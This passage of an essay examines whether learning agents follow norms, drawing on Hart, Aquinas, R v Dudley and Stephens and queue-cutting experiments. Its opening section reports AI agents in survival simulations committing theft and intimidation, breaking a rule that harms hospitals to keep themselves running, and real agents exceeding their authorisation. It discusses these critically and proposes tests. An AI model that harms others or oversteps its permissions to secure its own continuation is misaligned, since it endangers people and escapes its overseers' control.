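Emergence AI reports that the GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to take the actions that would have earned them energy, not because those actions were forbidden. They did not have to choose between crime and death, so the fact that they committed only two crimes is weak evidence that they respected norms, let alone that they treated them as constraints to obey even when obeying meant death. The GPT-4o robot's honesty was similarly weak evidence, because the robot died with food left.

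The order in the Claude town also has more than one possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that the town's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and that 98% of the votes were in favour. The agents may have agreed about the rules, or they may have been inclined to agree with whatever another agent proposed. Either tendency would keep the town orderly as long as no agent proposed crime.

Claude agents in the mixed town committed crimes, including theft and intimidation. The company suggests they learned these norms from the other models. If so, they learned in context, as Vaid's programmers did. But they may also have been defending themselves, or competing for energy with agents that cheated. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could let Claude agents read about other agents' crimes without being victims of them, or make energy plentiful in the mixed town and see whether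 the crimes stopped.

### Acting out a part

The instructions in these survival tests may encourage the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Chen and colleagues told the robot that avoiding death was always its top priority, and pointed out that it could rob other people of their food or steal it. *Emergence World* prohibited arson but listed it among the available tools, alongside punching and intimidating. A model trained on thousands of stories about desperate survivors may continue the story the way such stories usually go. The prompt can also encourage good behaviour. When Mohammadi and Yavari described the forbidden grid as "a major ethical violation", some models may have recognised a moral test and given the expected answer.

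For a language model, hunger is a number or a sentence in the prompt. Unlike in the drive model, nothing requires food to matter more as the number falls. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in training about how hungry characters behave and on how the prompt describes the situation.

An agent that is only playing a role can still do damage if its tools are real. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their authorisation.

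Researchers could test how much the story matters by keeping the choices and numbers the same and changing only the words. A version of the forbidden grid might describe power as points in a game, with no death when they run out, but keep the harm to hospitals. If the agents still broke the rule just as often, the threat to their survival could not be driving them. If they stopped, the threat must have mattered, but researchers still wouldn't know whether the agents had been weighing their survival against the rule or acting as they expected a threatened character to act.

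## Whether avoiding sanctions is following a norm, and whether need justifies breaking one

Two villagers leave the store alone. One expects his neighbours' anger if he takes a sack, and the other thinks that taking it would be wrong. On most days nobody could tell them apart, but a common philosophical argument implies that only the villager who thinks theft is wrong is following a norm. It runs as follows:

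- To follow a norm, an agent must treat it as a reason for acting.
- A reinforcement learner responds only to the reward it expects.
- Therefore a reinforcement learner never follows a norm, however reliably it complies.

If the argument is sound, the simulated agents that stopped planting the wrong berries learned how to avoid a zap and nothing more.

### Accepting a rule and predicting a penalty

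The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the distinction behind this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who take what he called the internal point of view accept a rule and use it to judge their own conduct and other people's. Others reject the rule but pay attention to it because breaking it tends to bring trouble. In Hart's example, drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop, but someone who had only recorded how drivers behave could treat it as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain.

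Both villagers can predict that a theft will make the neighbours angry. The one who accepts the norm also thinks a theft would justify their anger, even if he were the thief. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines compliance similarly. The agent must know that people in the community follow the norm and demand that others follow it too, and must try to follow it for that reason.

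Hart thought that people might accept rules out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do. An agent that came to accept a norm because doing so was beneficial could therefore still count as accepting it.

### Does a learner respond only to reward?

A learner that responds only to reward may still care about the norm itself, and not just about things like food or a quiet life, because reward is whatever the learner maximises. If a villager has internalised the norm, leaving the grain alone is rewarding in itself.

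One could object that he is only avoiding his own discomfort. Suppose someone offers him a drug that would remove his dislike of stealing. If he wanted only comfort, he should take the drug and then steal the grain. Whether a learner would do this depends on its design. A planner that judges future outcomes by its current reward function would refuse the drug, because it predicts a theft which that function penalises, while a planner that tries to maximise the reward it will actually receive would accept.

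A more serious objection is that an internalised dislike may be only a taste. A man who hates garlic avoids it even when he is alone, but he doesn't think others should. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, give the example of people who add milk to their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but who do demand that everyone queue for the coffee. A villager could similarly find stealing unpleasant and have no view about whether anyone else should steal. He would refrain from stealing without the threat of sanctions, but he would not have accepted the norm in Hart's sense.

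### Must a norm follower think about the norm?

People often comply with norms out of habit, which poses a problem for the premise that norm followers treat the norm as a reason. An experienced driver stops at a red light without considering why, and Heyes's Victorian child eventually stood up automatically. If following a norm means having it in mind as a reason at the time, neither of them is following one, and much ordinary human compliance isn't norm following.

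A defender of the argument can loosen the requirement. Perhaps the driver treats the light as a reason if she would mention the rule when asked why she stopped, and would accept criticism if she drove through. This looser requirement includes the driver and excludes a rat that avoids a lever because it once got a shock.

However, the looser requirement doesn't exclude every reinforcement learner. A learner that has only a table of stored values fails it, because nothing in the table records why the value for taking grain is low. A learner that also represents the norm, and can use it to judge what others do, might pass. The argument therefore applies only to agents that have nothing but stored values and predicted penalties. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) similarly argue that software agents should be able to reason about norms. They object that designers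 usually make forbidden actions unavailable, or have agents obey rules by design or to avoid punishment.

### Unwatched, bribed or released from the norm

Changing the villager's circumstances can help show why he doesn't steal. Suppose a sack is worth 2 to him. He may leave it alone because he expects a sanction of 5 for taking it, because he dislikes stealing as much as he would dislike losing 5, or because he accepts the norm for as long as the village holds it. The table shows what he would do if nobody were watching, if a stranger offered him 10 to steal a sack, and if the village had abolished the norm and its sanctions.

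| What holds him back | Unwatched | Bribed | Norm abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction | Takes | Takes | Takes |
| Dislike of stealing | Leaves it | Takes | Leaves it |
| Acceptance of the norm | Leaves it | Depends | Takes |

Offering a man a bribe to steal is the least informative test of whether he accepts a norm against stealing. He may accept the norm, steal for enough money, and then think that he did wrong. He may also treat the norm as what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The norm would then rule out stealing for a stranger's money but might not rule out stealing to feed his children, so he could refuse every bribe and still steal in a famine.

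Abolishing the norm is a more informative test, but only when its result is combined with that of leaving him unwatched. When nobody is watching, the villager who accepts the norm leaves the grain alone, like the one who dislikes stealing. Once the norm has gone, he takes it, like the one who fears sanctions. A villager with a habit of leaving the grain alone would at first be hard to tell from the one who dislikes stealing, because he would go on leaving it alone for a while in either case. The sanctions also have to end with the norm. If one neighbour went on hitting anyone who took grain after the village had declared it free to all, even the villager who had accepted the norm might leave it alone to avoid being hit.

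A learner can produce the pattern in the last row. In the simulations of Bayesian rule induction, agents lost a fixed amount for breaking any norm they believed in. Such an agent would likely comply even when alone and stop complying once it no longer believed the norm existed. But this loss doesn't give the agent a view of what others ought to do, so the agent meets only part of Hart's description.

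### One neighbour's dislike and a village's norm

Malle and colleagues object to reinforcement learning as a model of norms. They argue that, without further distinctions, an agent's reward function doesn't separate a community's norms from other people's personal preferences. Suppose a villager's neighbour hates whistling and shouts at him whenever he whistles, and the village shouts at him just as loudly when he takes grain. If the shouting lowers his reward by 3 in each case, a single reward function assigns the same value to both.

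The difference matters when circumstances change. If the neighbour moves away, the villager can whistle, but the norm against theft would still apply after any one person left.

One reply is that the learner can count how many people behave a certain way. If thirty households leave the store alone and only one objects to whistling, the learner has evidence that only theft is a matter for the whole village. Counting identifies a personal quirk, but it can't distinguish a norm from a preference that everybody shares, such as milk in coffee. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests a further clue, that people tend to follow a norm in very similar ways. In its beach example, people line up in an orderly way but eat their ice cream however they like. The clue is imperfect, since people may also behave alike because there is only one convenient way to do something.

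Another reply is to give the learner a separate place to store norms. Malle and colleagues propose a scheme in which each norm has five parts: a community, a context, an action, the proportion of people who comply, and how strongly people demand or forbid the action, from −1 for the firmest prohibition to 1 for the firmest demand. Whistling would then have no entry for the village, however loudly one neighbour shouts. The scheme lets the learner distinguish following a norm from avoiding sanctions, but it doesn't make the distinction easy to learn, because the learner still has to work out the entries from what people do and say.

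Malle and colleagues also want to split the reward function so that actions can have value apart from their results. An agent could then follow a norm without knowing what good it does, trusting that the community has a reason for it. That trust is useful when the norm is sound, but it would also lead the agent to follow harmful norms.

They similarly object that a reward based only on outcomes doesn't account for intentions, so a villager who mistakes the date of the distribution gets the same reward as a thief. Intentions become important when we ask whether the villager did wrong by breaking the norm, rather than whether he followed it.

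### Taking food in extreme need

In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that a starving person, or anyone else in imminent danger with no other remedy, may take what he needs from someone else's property, openly or in secret. He reasoned that material goods exist to meet human needs, and that dividing them among owners cannot cancel this purpose. He held that such taking is not, strictly speaking, theft, and that a person may also do it for a neighbour in equal need.

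The father who takes grain for his starving children could therefore be acting rightly, but only under strict conditions. If the neighbours would feed the children when asked, he must ask rather than take. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, added in 1625 that the right to take lapses when the owner is in equal need. In a famine that has reached every household, the store's owners may have no grain to spare.

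An English court was much stricter in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). The yacht Mignonette had sunk in the South Atlantic, leaving four men in an open boat with two tins of turnips. On the twentieth day Tom Dudley, the captain, killed Richard Parker, the 17-year-old cabin boy, with the agreement of Edwin Stephens, the mate. Parker was ill and probably dying. Dudley, Stephens and the fourth man, who had not agreed to the killing, ate his body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the three would probably have died without this food.

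The judges nevertheless held that necessity was no defence to murder. They asked who could judge necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of different lives. Dudley and Stephens had chosen the weakest person in the boat, although killing him was no more necessary than killing one of the men. The judges also denied that people always have a right to save themselves, citing the soldiers on the Birkenhead, whose duty was to die. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

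Aquinas was considering theft, while the judges were considering a killing. A stolen sack can be replaced, and its owner may have plenty left, but Parker was killed. Aquinas and the judges also disagreed about theft, however. The judges cited with approval the seventeenth-century jurist Matthew Hale, who had said that even extreme hunger does not justify stealing.

### Exception, justification and excuse

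Someone who defends the starving father might mean any of three things. The norm may contain an exception for starvation, in which case he has not broken it. He may have broken it but been justified, because his children's lives mattered more. Or he may have done the wrong thing but have an excuse, such as being too confused by hunger to think of asking for help. Aquinas treats extreme need as an exception, since he denies that the taking is theft.

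| Defence | Did he break the norm? | Was taking the grain right? | What a learner would have to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | No | Yes | The conditions under which the norm applies |
| Justification | Yes | Yes | The norm, and what outweighs it, separately |
| Excuse | Yes | No | What he knew and could control at the time |

The defences have different consequences. If the norm has an exception, the father may owe nothing. If he was justified in breaking it, he may still owe the village an apology and a sack of grain after the next harvest. In both cases, a neighbour who saw him at the door could rightly help him. If he only had an excuse, the neighbour should stop him and feed the children.

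A single stored value can't distinguish an exception, a justification and an excuse. In the earlier example, a meal was worth 28 to a villager at food level 2, and the norm against stealing subtracted 10. With an exception, the 10 disappears and stealing is worth 28. With a justification, the 10 remains and stealing is worth 18. With an excuse, stealing may also be worth 18, but asking for the same meal would have been worth 28 because it violates no norm. A learner that stores only a positive value for stealing when hungry will steal in all three cases, and it has no record of whether it owes anyone anything. Overriding a norm also isn't always justified. A man who robs the store to pay for drink lets something count for more than the norm too, but he has no justification.

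In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to classify intentional violations in communities that include artificial agents. In their examples, one driverless taxi speeds along an empty road to save time, and another speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A speed camera would record the same offence in both cases. The authors distinguish them by what argument the agent offers, whether it wants to avoid the sanction, and whether its choice depended on nobody seeing it. In the emergency, they keep the violation on record but waive the fine, so by the distinction above they treat it as a justified breach.

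Their question about secrecy is useful but not decisive. A father with a good justification may still steal from the store at night because he expects his neighbours to stop him before he can explain. Their treatment of excuses also fits him badly, because it classes a violation with an accepted excuse as "unintentional", and a man who steals under unbearable pressure knows what he is doing.

A community might avoid some of these difficulties by looking at what the norm is for. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that responsible agents must respect norms but depart from them when blind obedience would make things worse. The store exists to keep the village alive through the winter, and letting a child starve beside it would defeat that purpose, as would emptying it in November. An agent that reasons this way has to predict how its violation will affect everyone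 else, which a hungry agent may do poorly.

### When people accept queue-jumping

Experiments on queues show how people judge exceptions when much less is at stake. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. One customer had dropped his spoon, another was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and another wanted a soda. Participants said whether cutting was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the cutter and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut the line.

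Participants' acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees with the reason for it. The results did not fit a simple ban on cutting, or a rule that people may cut only if they don't want the main thing the line is for. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most strongly linked to acceptance.

Within each scenario, ratings of how much the cutter would benefit made no detectable difference to participants' answers. This does not necessarily count against need as a justification, because the test did not compare scenarios. Participants may have agreed that a diabetic has a better claim than someone who wants a soda, even if small disagreements about how much the diabetic would gain did not affect their answers.

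The researchers also built a model in which features of the situation affect people's estimates of the consequences, which then affect their judgement. In a 2025 summary under the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues report that the best version predicted 79% of individual answers. A general-purpose machine-learning program did equally well, so this accuracy doesn't show that people reason through the steps in the model.

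People might instead decide by imagining what everyone in the line would agree to. Levine (2024) calls the result of this imagined negotiation a "virtual bargain". White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, tested the idea with cartoons of children lining up for a snack. They borrowed a model of when self-interested people would let someone in a hurry go first, on the understanding that others will do the same for them later. The arrangement is stable if

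δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [c_L/(c_H − c_L)] × 1/[α(1 − α)]

Here c_H is the cost of waiting for people in a hurry, c_L is the cost for everyone else, and α is the proportion of people in a hurry. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next time they queue. Suppose waiting costs 5 to someone in a hurry and 1 to others. If half of all people are in a hurry, the arrangement is stable when δ is at least 0.5. If only one in ten is in a hurry, δ must be at least about 0.74, because people seldom benefit from the favour themselves. The threshold is the same if nine in ten are in a hurry, because almost everyone then wants to go first.

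The two studies had 48 and 200 participants after attention checks. Participants were more willing to accept cutting when the model predicted a stable arrangement, and much less willing when the cutter would get a snack without having waited for it. In the second study, their judgements also depended on what a child had already given up and received, as when a child had waited his turn but half his cookies were crushed. The full model matched average judgements closely, but the researchers fitted it to those same judgements and report large differences between individuals.

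Under the model, self-interested people would agree to an exception for hunger at the village store as long as hunger is fairly common and most families expect to need help at some point. The model's result is strange for very rare emergencies, because these people would have little reason to agree to an exception. Most people would presumably let a choking stranger go first for a glass of water even if they never expected to choke themselves, and concern for the stranger explains this better than a self-interested bargain does.

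### Why a learning history does not settle whether an act was wrong

Awad and colleagues describe their work as a study of what people think is right, not of what is right. Explaining why someone broke a norm is similarly different from judging whether they should have. If researchers knew every reward and punishment a villager had ever received, and could calculate exactly why he valued taking the sack more than leaving it, they still wouldn't know whether he could have asked for food, or whether the sack was another family's last. Two villagers with identical histories could each take a sack, and only one of them might be justified.

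Explaining how people learned to comply with a norm doesn't justify the norm. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, some players punished others for not contributing to a wasteful project. They may have learned to do so in an ordinary way, but that doesn't make the project worth supporting.

Even if reward and punishment produce all our moral judgements, those judgements may still be right or wrong. A child may learn that 7 × 8 = 56 because her teacher praises the correct answer. The praise explains why she believes it but doesn't affect whether it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths of this kind, and the way people learn norms doesn't settle the question.

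What someone has learned from experience can still affect how much to blame them. A newcomer who grew up where everyone took grain freely has a good excuse the first time he takes a sack, but the family that was counting on it goes hungry.
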